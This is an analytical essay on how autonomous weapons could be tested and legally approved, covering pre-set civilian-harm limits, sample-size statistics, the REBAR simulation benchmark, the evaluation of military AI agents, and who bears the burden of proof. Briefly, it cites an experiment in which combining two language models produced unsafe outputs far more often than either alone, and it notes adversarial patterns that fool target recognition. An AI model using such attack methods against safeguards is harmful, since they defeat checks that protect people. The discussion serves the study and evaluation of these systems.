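A weapon's accuracy in recognising the wounded is harder to score, because even a doctor may be unable to tell from the air whether a man lying still is dying or hiding. The law only requires attackers to spare those they could reasonably recognise as wounded, so examiners would first have to decide what a reasonable person would have seen through the same camera.

These cases weaken the argument that a crude weapon is lawful wherever there are no civilians. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to the experts' meeting in Geneva, Lieblich (2016) points out that a desert full of enemy soldiers may include some who want to surrender, and concludes that some discretion is always necessary when the targets are people. The problem does not arise for a weapon that only shoots down missiles.

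### Deciding proportionality before launch

The main reply is that a machine does not have to judge proportionality if a person has already done so. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that an officer program the weapon with the most civilian harm it may accept for each type of target. They think harm to one civilian would generally be reasonable for destroying an enemy tank in a high-intensity war. If destroying tanks does not justify even that much harm, the commander should not launch the weapon. As with the threshold for doubt, officers could adjust the limit before launch or by radio afterwards.

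Cummings's proposal in Technology and Society divides the work similarly: the commander who certifies the target also judges proportionality, and the engineers are responsible for how well the weapon identifies that target. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats human judgement as shared among designers, commanders and operators. It argues that the constraints a commander sets early can matter more than a last-minute intervention, but acknowledges that commanders rarely know how the surroundings may change.

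This reply makes testing much more manageable. Examiners would need to show that the weapon recognises its targets, estimates harm to nearby civilians and obeys its limits, all of which they can measure. But the test results cannot then replace human judgement on proportionality, because they show only that the weapon will carry out a judgement someone has already made, not whether that judgement was good.

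The arrangement works best when the officer has little to foresee. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that limits on the weapons' targets and locations are loosening.

### A bus that arrives after launch

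A limit on civilian deaths can work even in a situation that the officer who set it never considered. Suppose an officer sets the limit at one civilian death per tank and launches a drone. Twenty minutes later, a bus with 30 passengers stops beside a tank. The drone cannot count the passengers through the roof, but engineers can program it to treat every bus as full. If it recognises the bus, it holds fire because the expected deaths are far above the limit.

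People have done worse in a similar situation. On 12 April 1999 a NATO crew dropped a laser-guided bomb on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train came into view while the bomb was falling. NATO said the man guiding the bomb noticed the train with less than a second to go. A critic calculated that he had longer, but the committee thought he probably still had less than seven or eight seconds. After the bomb hit the train, he aimed a second one at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and was hit again. At least ten people died. A machine that watched the whole picture might have noticed the train sooner, but this would have helped only if the bomb could still turn away. The committee was divided over whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb, so examiners might well have disagreed about the right answer too.

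The limit is less reliable when the military advantage changes. Suppose a cyclist, rather than a bus, stops beside the tank. One expected death is within the limit, so the drone fires. That may be lawful if the tank is about to attack the brigade at the bridge. If the brigade has already taken another route, killing the cyclist may be excessive, but the drone's sensors detect the same tank and cyclist in both cases. The officer could lower the limit by radio, unless the enemy is jamming the link.

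The limit can also be too strict. If the tank beside the bus is about to shell a crowded hospital, a person might reasonably decide to attack, but the limit would still prevent the drone from attacking.

A limit of one civilian death for each tank also permits 20 deaths if the drone finds 20 tanks, although destroying the last few tanks may bring little military advantage once the column has stopped. An ICTY trial chamber suggested in 2000 that repeated attacks in the grey area of the law might be unlawful when taken together. The committee read this narrowly and said that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. An officer could avoid the question by also limiting total civilian deaths for the whole flight.

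If the limit on expected civilian harm is zero, most of these difficulties disappear. When the attacker expects no civilian harm, the harm cannot be excessive, whatever the tank is worth. Judging proportionality then depends on detecting civilians and predicting blast, and tests can score both. The army has to give up many lawful attacks, as it would under the rule against firing near people that Anderson and Waxman expected responsible states to adopt first. A performance standard can therefore cover proportionality without a correct answer for every case, but only by making the machine more cautious than the law requires.

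### The duty to exercise discretion

Critics reject the idea of deciding in advance. Human Rights Watch argues that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the attack, and that a decision to deploy a weapon is not a decision to attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also holds that the law requires people to make context-specific assessments. Supporters can reply that a commander who launches a cruise missile decides long before it lands, and nobody considers such missiles unlawful for that reason. But that commander has thought about one particular building, whereas the officer with the drone has thought only about tanks on a certain road. The reply is convincing for a short flight over a quiet road, but much less so for a week-long flight over a city.

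Lieblich bases a more principled objection on work with the law professor Eyal Benvenisti. They see much of modern war as a form of government, in which powerful states decide the fate of foreign civilians whom nobody else can protect. They argue that officials with such power must consider each case and may not bind themselves in advance, because people deserve to have someone consider their individual circumstances and because fixed rules produce bad decisions in a complicated world. Lieblich and Benvenisti read this duty into Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and apply it up to the last moment before firing.

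Lieblich replies to Schmitt and Thurnher that if the programmer or commander exercised discretion beforehand, nobody exercises it when it matters. A commander who cannot predict the weapon's behaviour has not really decided anything. If its behaviour is fully predictable, the weapon is too simple to comply with the law, and if someone can adjust it until the last minute, it may not be autonomous. Lieblich adds that having the weapon freeze in complex situations does not help, because recognising complexity also takes discretion.

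The weak step in the argument is the claim that a predictable weapon must be too simple. The drone with a limit of zero is fairly predictable, and it can be simple because it only attacks tanks with no civilians nearby. It can hold fire whenever it detects a person or an object it cannot identify, so it does not have to recognise complexity in general. It may fail to detect them, but a test can measure how often.

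The experiment by Statman and colleagues also weakens the argument from good decisions. Officers with full discretion reached very different answers about the same case, so discretion at the last moment may not protect civilians as well as Lieblich hopes. The argument from respect does not depend on results, so no test can refute it. But "constant care" does not obviously require a person to think about each victim, and artillery crews who fire at map coordinates cannot do so.

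Lieblich limits the objection to machines that lack humanlike metacognition, roughly the ability to reflect on their own thinking. In 2016 he had pre-programmed algorithms in mind. Language models fit his description less well because they can consider facts that nobody listed in advance. This ability also makes them harder to predict, and it does not establish whether they exercise discretion in his sense.

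If the objection is right, it also rules out some forms of human control. An officer who sets limits on target, area and time and then leaves the weapon alone has bound his discretion in advance, whether or not the weapon has passed a test. The duty Lieblich describes therefore supports human approval of each attack, but only if the person approving has the time and information to refuse.

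## How much testing a performance claim needs

The safety of a drone that may fire only when no civilians are nearby depends on how reliably it notices them. Suppose a standard requires it to overlook a civilian in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000. Showing that it meets this standard takes thousands of staged encounters, even if the drone notices the civilian every time.

### Tests without a failure

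A clean test does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more or less likely, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean run became very unlikely, and by convention they draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. A hundred trials without a failure give a bound of 3%, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 such trials.

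A weapon that meets the standard can easily fail such a test. If the drone overlooks a civilian once in 2,000 encounters, its error rate is half what the standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Examiners could allow one failure, but they would need about 4,740 trials to establish the same bound, and the drone would still pass only about a third of the time.

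Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. That estimate would take even more miles if the cars were safer, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

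Waymo's driverless taxis have covered 271 million miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). The company says they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Injuries are common enough that, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, such a comparison could begin after a few million miles. A comparison of deaths would need slightly more than 271 million miles, even if nobody had died.

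Waymo gathered its evidence by running a taxi service. An army could also gather evidence in real use, at less risk, by letting the drone choose targets on patrols while operators decide whether to fire. If the road carries five civilian vehicles an hour and each flight lasts two hours, observing 3,000 vehicles would take 300 flights. An army that already patrols the road could do this, but someone would have to establish afterwards what each vehicle was.

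### Comparing a machine with people

If the standard is human performance, examiners have to measure the people too, and both measurements are uncertain. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of trials. It depends on two risks that the examiners choose. The usual choices are a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. If the two error rates are a and b, and m is their average, each side needs

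n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² ÷ (a − b)²

trials. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The squared difference at the end matters most, because small differences need very large tests.

| Machine's error rate | Human error rate | Trials needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,750 |
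| 3% | 5% | about 1,500 |
| 3% | 2% | about 3,800 |

The last two rows compare the road-patrolling drone with the tired crew and the rested crew. They count only civilian vehicles, so measuring how many tanks the drone and the crews miss takes a separate set of trials. The numbers also apply to only one set of conditions. If the army wants a separate answer for each combination of four kinds of terrain and three levels of visibility, the 1,500 trials become 18,000.

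Testing the operator may be harder to organise than testing the machine. A realistic test has to include watching a nearly empty road at the end of a night shift, which is very different from clicking through 1,500 pictures in a day. If five vehicles pass an hour, watching 1,500 of them takes 300 hours. If the operator counts as tired only in the last two hours of each shift, the test takes 150 night shifts.

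### Showing that a machine is no worse

Under a parity standard, the machine only has to be as good as the operators. If it passed whenever the comparison above showed no significant difference, an army could get a bad weapon approved by testing it too little. Suppose the drone and the crew each look at 100 civilian vehicles, and the drone misidentifies 4 while the crew misidentifies 2. The difference is not statistically significant, yet the results are compatible with the drone having an error rate more than 6 percentage points higher than the crew's.

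Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s on whether treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had failed to find a difference.

A "no worse than" test, or non-inferiority test, starts from the opposite assumption. Examiners choose a margin, say 1 percentage point, and assume that the machine is worse than people by at least that much. The machine passes only if the results rule this out, meaning that the upper end of the confidence interval for its error rate is below the human rate plus the margin. A small test produces a wide interval, so too little testing makes the machine less likely to pass.

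Sayers, Crowther and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the sample size required to establish whether a medical device is...*, worked this out for artificial hips, which should fail in no more than 5% of cases within ten years. The same arithmetic applies to a drone that has to match crews known to misidentify 5% of civilian vehicles. If its true rate is also 5%, and it should have a 90% chance of passing, the number of trials for a margin d is

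n = 0.05 × 0.95 × ((1.96 + 1.28) ÷ d)²

This gives 555 trials for a margin of 3 points, about 5,000 for 1 point and about 20,000 for half a point. No number of trials is enough for a margin of zero. British and Dutch rules for hip implants required only 500 to still be under observation at the end of the ten years, which Sayers and colleagues found far too few for a narrow margin.

A machine that is better than people needs less testing. If the drone's true rate is 3%, about 760 vehicles are enough to show that it is below 5%. Showing that it is below 4%, and therefore at least one percentage point better than the crews, takes about 3,060. Cummings's requirement in Technology and Society that a weapon be "significantly better" than people has to include a margin of this kind, because a large enough test can make even a tiny advantage statistically significant.

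No calculation can supply the margin. If crews misidentify 5% of civilian vehicles, a margin of 1 percentage point accepts up to 10 additional mistakes per 1,000 vehicles, and someone has to decide that this is tolerable. In *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025) discuss medical trials in which the extra failures are deaths. They write that the honest name would be "acceptable-inferiority trials", and ask to whom the inferiority is acceptable. The European medicines regulator wrote in 2005 that when a treatment is meant to prevent death, it is "very difficult to justify a non-inferiority margin of any size".

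Willems and colleagues think the regulator went too far, because patients may reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of dying in exchange for another benefit. They advise a trial that tests whether certain heart patients can do without an implanted defibrillator. By their estimate, the trial's margin would allow an annual risk of death of about 5.26% instead of 4.75%, because patients without the implant avoid the severe complications it can cause. They want patients to have a say in the margin. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* similarly recommends that a panel including patients set the margin in advance, and that the margin be smaller when deaths are at stake.

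This justification does not apply well to weapons. The heart patient bears the extra risk, gets the benefit and can decline to take part. With the drone, civilians on the road bear the risk without being asked, while the army gets faster strikes or needs fewer operators. A margin that lets the machine do worse than people is therefore hard to defend unless civilians also gain something, for example because the drone carries a smaller warhead than the aircraft it replaces. A margin that requires the machine to do better than people is much easier to defend. It can still be too strict, as Willems and colleagues warn about medical margins, if rejecting a decent drone means that the army shells the road instead.

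Margins can also add up. If each new drone's error rate only has to be within one percentage point of the last approved drone's, the accepted error rate can rise from 5% to 6%, then 7%, then 8%. Examiners can prevent this by comparing every drone model with people rather than with the last one approved.

### When 3,000 trials count for much less

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Neither is usually true.

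The drones in the earlier example fail whenever a certain haze makes lorries look like tanks, which happens on 2% of days. An army that tested one on 3,000 vehicles over ten days would have an 82% chance of never encountering the haze. To be 95% sure of including at least one hazy day, it would have to test on about 150 different days, however many vehicles passed on each. Tests of human operators have a similar weakness. If five operators look at 300 vehicles each, the army learns a lot about those five people but much less about its crews in general.

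Simulated trials cost little, and examiners can produce haze whenever they like. But additional runs only give a more precise estimate of how the weapon behaves in the simulator. If simulated civilians always walk upright, examiners could do a million runs without learning that the software overlooks people who are crouching or carrying mattresses on their heads.

Results from real terrain may not transfer to other places either. An insurance institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A prediction for San Francisco based on the Phoenix result would have greatly overstated the reduction in crashes. The gap has been worse for cluster munitions, which left many more unexploded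 bomblets in the field than in tests.

In war, an enemy also looks for the weapon's mistakes. A paint pattern that makes the software mistake a lorry for a tank might appear by chance in 1 picture in 10,000, which barely affects the measured error rate. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every lorry in the district to draw fire. Examiners can hire people to search for such patterns, but if the search finds none, they have no equivalent of the 3/n rule for estimating how likely the enemy is to find one.

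The 3,000 trials apply to one version of the software, and repeating them after monthly updates would take 36,000 trials a year. The army could run each new version on the old recordings in a few hours. But if the engineers used those recordings to correct earlier mistakes, the new version will do better on them than on the road, even if nobody meant to game the test. Each update therefore needs to be tested on at least some recordings that the engineers have not seen.

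### The REBAR benchmark

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test many of these things in simulation, developed with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It starts from an advisory board's proposal that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It divides these five principles into 43 attributes, such as object detection, and then into 121 kinds of behaviour and 135 "observables", which software can check in the records of a simulated flight. One observable is whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. In the paper's example, the drone passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is in view.

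A language model turns a written description of a mission into settings for the simulator, and other software produces variations on it. Examiners can also replace the drone's vision with perfect information about the scene. If the drone still makes the wrong choice, the fault lies in its reasoning.

Each observable has a difficulty, on a scale up to 100, which depends on conditions such as rain, fog, altitude and time of day. A flight's difficulty is that of its easiest condition. If a drone flies at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, in some fog and very light rain, the flight rates only 20, because the rain rates 20 and the other conditions rate higher. This rule prevents a drone from earning a high rating for flying in thick fog when everything else was easy. The drawback is that a flight in the thickest fog at noon without rain gets the same rating as one in perfect weather, so a failure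 caused by fog looks like a failure at an easy task.

The scoring rule is stranger. In the paper's worked example, the drone attempts three tasks, A, B and C, in each of two runs. A and B belong to one kind of behaviour and C to another, and both kinds belong to the same attribute. A group's score is the lowest difficulty among the tasks that the drone passed. The group's "confidence" is the share of tasks passed, which is not statistical confidence.

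| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, difficulty 30 | passed | failed |
| Task B, difficulty 80 | passed | passed |
| Task C, difficulty 50 | passed | passed |
| A and B together | score 30, confidence 100% | score 80, confidence 50% |
| Whole attribute | score 30, confidence 100% | score 50, confidence 67% |

The drone fails the easiest task in the second run, which raises its score for A and B from 30 to 80 and lowers the confidence to 50%. Averaged over both runs, the attribute gets a score of 40 with 83% confidence. If the drone had passed every task in both runs, the score would have been 30 with 100% confidence.

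Diller and colleagues chose this rule because it records successes and failures separately, so anyone who reads both numbers can see what happened. A regulator who set a minimum score and ignored confidence would reward drones for failing easy tasks. The confidence figure can also hide a failure. The paper's formula counts how many of the groups one level down have a score. In the second run both groups have one, so the formula gives the whole attribute a confidence of 100%. The worked example gets 67% because it counts individual tasks instead. Requiring a minimum pass rate for each important task at each level of difficulty would be safer.

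The test used a small simulated drone that searched an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marked what it found. Diller and colleagues ran it in 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone was good at recognising civilians, enemy forces and other objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should not have, even at low levels of difficulty. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

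The result supports testing precautions separately from distinction. This drone recognised the bystanders but still marked the targets beside them, so it would have passed a standard that measured only recognition.

The test provides much weaker evidence of what the drone does well. If the 215 configurations were spread evenly, each level would have about 18, and 18 flights without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 15%. The test also covered only one drone in one simulator, without human operators for comparison. Diller and colleagues add that simulation cannot measure whether a physical off-switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering.

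### AI agents and the assumptions of ordinary testing

Testing is even harder when the system is an AI agent, a program built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and sources, and remembers what it has done. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use such agents to scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked whether existing methods could deliver such testing. They collected 240 testing practices, mainly American, British and NATO, and found that these depend on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

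| What ordinary testing assumes | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two similar orders may have very different effects, such as moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack |
| Testers know what inputs the system will get | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | New ones join after approval |
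| Repeated trials are independent and the system is stable | Each step affects the next, and the agent remembers earlier runs |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent changes its priorities, perhaps because it misread the commander's intent |
| Parts behave the same way once combined | Plans from several agents may each be sound but contradict one another |
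| A person can supervise | Recommendations arrive so fast that approval becomes automatic |

The fourth assumption, which the 3/n rule depends on, is that every trial tests the same system. If an agent remembers its earlier trials, the system in trial 3,000 differs from the one in trial 1. Examiners can erase its memory before each trial, but then they are testing a system the army does not intend to use.

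The seventh assumption matters when an army tests components separately. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two language models got unsafe results 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The models were not military systems, but the experiment shows that components that test well separately may still be unsafe together.

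These arguments concern agents that advise commanders, not weapons that fire. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have better methods. A road-patrolling drone with frozen software and no memory between flights avoids most of the problems in the table. Those problems would apply if an agent chose the drone's patrol route or which vehicles it looks for.

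Richard and colleagues think tests can still support narrower claims about agents. Examiners can limit the agent to a defined mission, judge every step it takes instead of only the result, measure how much its behaviour varies between identical runs, and have software block any action that breaks a written rule. The army can also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, periodically give it and the system in service the same inputs, and compare what they do. Test results would have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Commanders would then have to keep renewing the decision to use the system.

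## Who must prove what before a weapon is fielded

Suppose the army with the road-patrolling drone has had time to test it on only 200 civilian vehicles. The drone mistook 6 of them for tanks, a rate of 3%, while the crews misidentify 5%. With so few vehicles tested, the drone's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to about 6%, so it might be worse than the crews. The army still has to decide whether the drone may fire by itself.

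People who disagree about such a case often use "burden of proof" to mean different things. Some mean the duty to produce the evidence, which could fall on the army, the manufacturer or the weapon's critics. Others mean how strong the evidence has to be, which lawyers call the standard of proof. If every error rate seemed equally likely before the test, the result makes it about 88% likely that the drone's true error rate is below 5%. That is enough if the standard is "more likely than not", but not if the army has to be 95% sure. Strictly, the burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the question.

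A law could require the army to run the tests and still let it use the drone unless the results show that the crews are better. With 200 vehicles and a 95% standard, the results cannot establish whether the drone is better or worse than the crews, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. The burden matters less as the army tests more vehicles, and after several thousand it would rarely decide the outcome, at least for conditions like those of the test.

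### Lawful unless a rule forbids it

One possible default is that states may do whatever international law does not forbid. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas because no rule of international law forbade it. The court held that nobody may presume restrictions on a state's independence. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, took a similar approach in its 1996 opinion on nuclear arms, observing that states make weapons unlawful by prohibiting them, so a weapon needs no rule authorising it. No treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as such. On this view, a state may use them until somebody identifies a rule that they break.

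Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, looked for such a rule and found none. (Reisner used to head the Israeli army's international law department.) They write that a weapon is unlawful in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature, if it causes unnecessary suffering (as shells full of glass shards do, because glass does not show up on an X-ray), or if nobody can control its effects, like those of a virus. Autonomy alone meets none of these conditions. A drone may make decisions that its operators cannot predict, but the effects of its warhead remain limited. States have also long used autonomous weapons. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the example of the American Fido torpedo, which hunted German submarines by sound in the Second World War.

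The weakest premise is that existing rules pose no obstacle. Anderson and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on the weapon having parameters reliable enough to strike targets on the same legal terms as a human soldier, and the parties to the dispute do not know whether it does. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, complain that this framing reduces almost every legal question to one about technology, to which a lawyer can only answer, "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …". They want lawyers to ask first what the law requires of design, testing and authorisation before anyone uses the weapon.

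The duties to verify targets and to presume civilian status when in doubt already restrict how an army may use the drone. An army that could have measured its drone's error rate and chose not to can hardly claim to have done everything feasible. The argument from freedom is therefore a fairly convincing defence of building and owning the drone, but it does not show that the army may release it over a particular road after testing it on 200 vehicles.

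### No use without proof of safety

The opposite default bars the weapon until someone shows it is safe. Its supporters rely on three parts of international law, but none quite establishes this default.

Under the Martens clause, as worded in Additional Protocol I, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them, and that the weapons offend against both humanity and conscience. As evidence of public conscience, it cited an international survey in which 56% of 1,002 people opposed developing and using them, and an American survey in which 68% of those with a view opposed the move towards them. Among active-duty military personnel in the American survey, 73% were opposed.

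Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force. Some treat humanity and conscience as independent tests that can make a weapon unlawful, while others use them only to interpret existing rules whose meaning is in doubt. Critics quoted by Human Rights Watch call the clause a mere failsafe for gaps in the law, and consider such gaps rare. The history of blinding lasers supports the more modest readings. The clause strongly influenced the negotiations on them, as Human Rights Watch points out, but states still had to write a treaty to ban them.

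The weakest premise in the argument from the clause is that the principle of humanity counts against the weapon even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes. If the drone would attack 30 civilian vehicles where the crews would attack 50, that principle could just as well favour the drone. The surveys do not settle this, since someone who dislikes the idea of such weapons might still accept one that demonstrably spared civilians. The clause resolves doubts about the law, so it is also of little use with the drone's 200 vehicles, where the doubt is about an error rate.

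A second argument starts from Article 36 of the Protocol, which obliges a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. Supporters of the precautionary default can argue that a state which cannot determine this has not done its duty and so may not proceed. This is a good argument about who has to produce the evidence. It is a weaker argument for a ban in case of doubt, because Article 36 does not specify how certain the state has to be or what follows if an honest review is inconclusive. The United States and Israel have also not joined the Protocol, although Anderson and colleagues note that both have long reviewed their weapons in a similar way.

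The third argument rests on the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons meet these conditions because the harm to civilians would be serious, the weapons would be hard to get rid of once armies had them, and nobody has proved whether better technology will solve the problems. It also argues that negotiating and implementing a treaty costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

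The Rio wording is too weak to support this default. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not bar a technology until its makers prove it safe. The claim about cost is the more serious weakness, because Human Rights Watch counts the expense of the treaty but, in this argument, leaves out the civilians whom a better weapon would have spared. Anderson and colleagues describe the precautionary principle as a preference for low risk even when that means giving up large benefits, and here those benefits may include saving civilian lives.

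### What withholding the weapon costs

A simple example shows how the two kinds of harm compare. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles use the army's roads each month, and every vehicle mistaken for a tank comes under attack. The crews misidentify 5%, so they make 50 wrongful attacks. Before any trials on the road, the army's engineers think there is a 70% chance that the drone will misidentify 3% of vehicles, and a 30% chance that something they have overlooked will push the rate to 9%. (The example leaves out missed tanks.)

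| Wrongful attacks per month | Drone is better (70% chance) | Drone is worse (30% chance) | Average | Can the army reverse the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the drone on every road | 30 | 90 | 48 | Only if it notices the problem and is willing to give up the drone |
| Keep the crews | 50 | 50 | 50 | Yes, it can introduce the drone later |
| Use the drone on one road in ten | 48 | 54 | 49.8 | Fairly easily, since the crews are still at work |

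Keeping the crews results in two additional wrongful attacks a month on average, and twenty if the drone is better. No later decision can bring those victims back. They are also easier to overlook than the people a drone kills, because nobody can identify whom the drone would have spared.

Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Medical regulators who delay a new drug can say that the disease killed the patients who died in the meantime. The distinction gives little support to the precautionary view for weapons, because the same army attacks the vehicles whichever option it chooses.

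If the drone may save G wrongful attacks a month or add L, and q is the chance that it is better, using it reduces the expected number when

q > L/(L + G).

In the example G is 20 and L is 40, so the drone has to be more than two-thirds likely to be better. This standard of proof comes from a formula with the same form as the one for deciding whether to fire at a doubtful object. "More likely than not" is the right standard only if the possible loss equals the possible gain. Requiring the army to be 95% sure makes sense on these grounds only if the possible loss is 19 times the possible gain. In the example it is twice the gain, which justifies a much less strict standard.

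One good reason to demand more than two-thirds anyway is that an army that wants the drone will often be the one estimating q. The drone does slightly better than the crews at 70% and slightly worse at 65%, so a little optimism is enough to change the result. A stricter standard leaves room for that error.

The other reason is that the crews may not be the best alternative. Human Rights Watch responds to the military case for autonomy by arguing that weapons that keep a person in the decision can use comparable technology and be just as precise. Suppose the army gives the crews the drone's recognition software as an adviser, and their wrongful attacks fall from 50 a month to 35. Replacing these crews with the drone could then prevent only 5 wrongful attacks a month but could add 55, so the drone has to be about 92% likely to be better to justify fielding it. Giving crews the software is the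 strongest answer to the charge that precaution leads to more deaths. It does not work where a person is too slow or the enemy jams the radio link, and in those cases withholding the drone can still lead to more deaths.

### Waiting for evidence, and fielding in stages

The army could also test the drone before deciding whether to use it. Suppose the war will last another year, and a month of trials, with the crews still deciding when to fire, would show which error rate is correct. The army would then use the drone or the crews, whichever is better, which gives an average of 36 wrongful attacks a month. The total for the year would be 50 in the trial month plus 36 in each of the other eleven, or 446, compared with 576 if the army used the drone everywhere from the start and never reconsidered.

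Trials can also take too long. If they last t months of a war that will last T, waiting beats immediate and permanent use when

t/T < (1 − q)L ÷ (qG).

With the numbers in the table, the limit is about 0.86, so the army should be willing to wait up to ten months out of twelve. If the drone is already 95% likely to be better, the limit falls to about 0.1, and trials longer than five or six weeks do more harm than good. A long delay is therefore hard to justify when the evidence is already strong or the war will soon be over.

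Waiting is useful only if somebody gathers evidence in the meantime. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed a moratorium on testing and using autonomous weapons until states agreed on a framework. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit development and production too. Either measure might be worthwhile for other reasons, such as preventing an arms race, but a strict version would leave the chance that the drone is better at 70% indefinitely. A human control rule avoids this problem because it allows testing.

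The figure of 576 also assumes that the army never withdraws the drone. If it noticed within a month that the drone was worse and withdrew it at once, using the drone immediately would lead to 444 wrongful attacks over the year, about the same as waiting. How long an army should wait therefore depends largely on whether it would withdraw a bad weapon. Human Rights Watch doubts that armies would, because governments are reluctant to give up weapons they have invested heavily in, especially if their rivals have them. The crews may also be out of practice or in other jobs by then.

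Fielding the drone in stages reduces this risk. If the army uses it on only one road in ten, a bad drone adds 4 wrongful attacks a month instead of 40, and the army still has working crews to fall back on. But the army also takes longer to learn whether the drone is good. In the first month the drone would meet about 100 civilian vehicles and attack roughly 3 of them if it is good, or 9 if it is bad. One month of results is not always enough to tell the difference, though two or three months usually would be. This kind of precaution is compatible with a performance standard. Anderson and colleagues quote other researchers who count "initially limiting use" among precautionary measures.

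Patrols on which the drone identifies targets without firing should come first, but they can't reveal every problem. An enemy may behave differently once the drone starts firing by itself, and officers may launch it in conditions for which nobody approved it. Limited use would reveal such problems, but it would put people living along the chosen road at risk. The army could choose a road with little traffic, but it would then learn less about how the drone performs on busy roads.

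Human Rights Watch's main objection to limited use is that it does not stay limited. Supporters of cluster munitions used to defend them with the example of an isolated target in a desert, but armies went on to use them in populated areas. One remedy is to make permission for each stage expire. If permission to use the drone on the first road lapses after three months unless the army shows that the drone met the standard, the army bears the burden of proof at every stage, and if it does nothing, the decision returns to the crews. This works only if someone can enforce the expiry date during a war.

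### Who has argued for what

Cummings wrote in Technology and Society that industry and the armed services should have to prove a weapon's performance and safety. If a test was inconclusive, people would therefore keep the decision for targets that move or appear during the fighting. It makes sense to put the burden on industry and the armed services because they control the weapon, the test ranges and most of the data, and a critic who had to prove a weapon unsafe would need the military's permission to test it.

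Cummings also wanted the United States to stop indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents, which would give them a financial reason to look for faults before the army buys a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, American contractors are currently immune from suits by victims if they follow the government's specifications and do not deliberately mislead the military.

No test result would be enough for Human Rights Watch, which holds that technological improvements cannot overcome the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill. It quotes Heyns, for whom the moral question overrides everything else, whatever the weapon's "level of technical competence". The burden and standard of proof are irrelevant to this moral argument, but they matter to the organisation's precautionary argument, which depends on uncertainty and would become much weaker if trials showed that a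 weapon was better than people. Anyone persuaded only by the precautionary argument should be willing to accept some autonomous weapons eventually.

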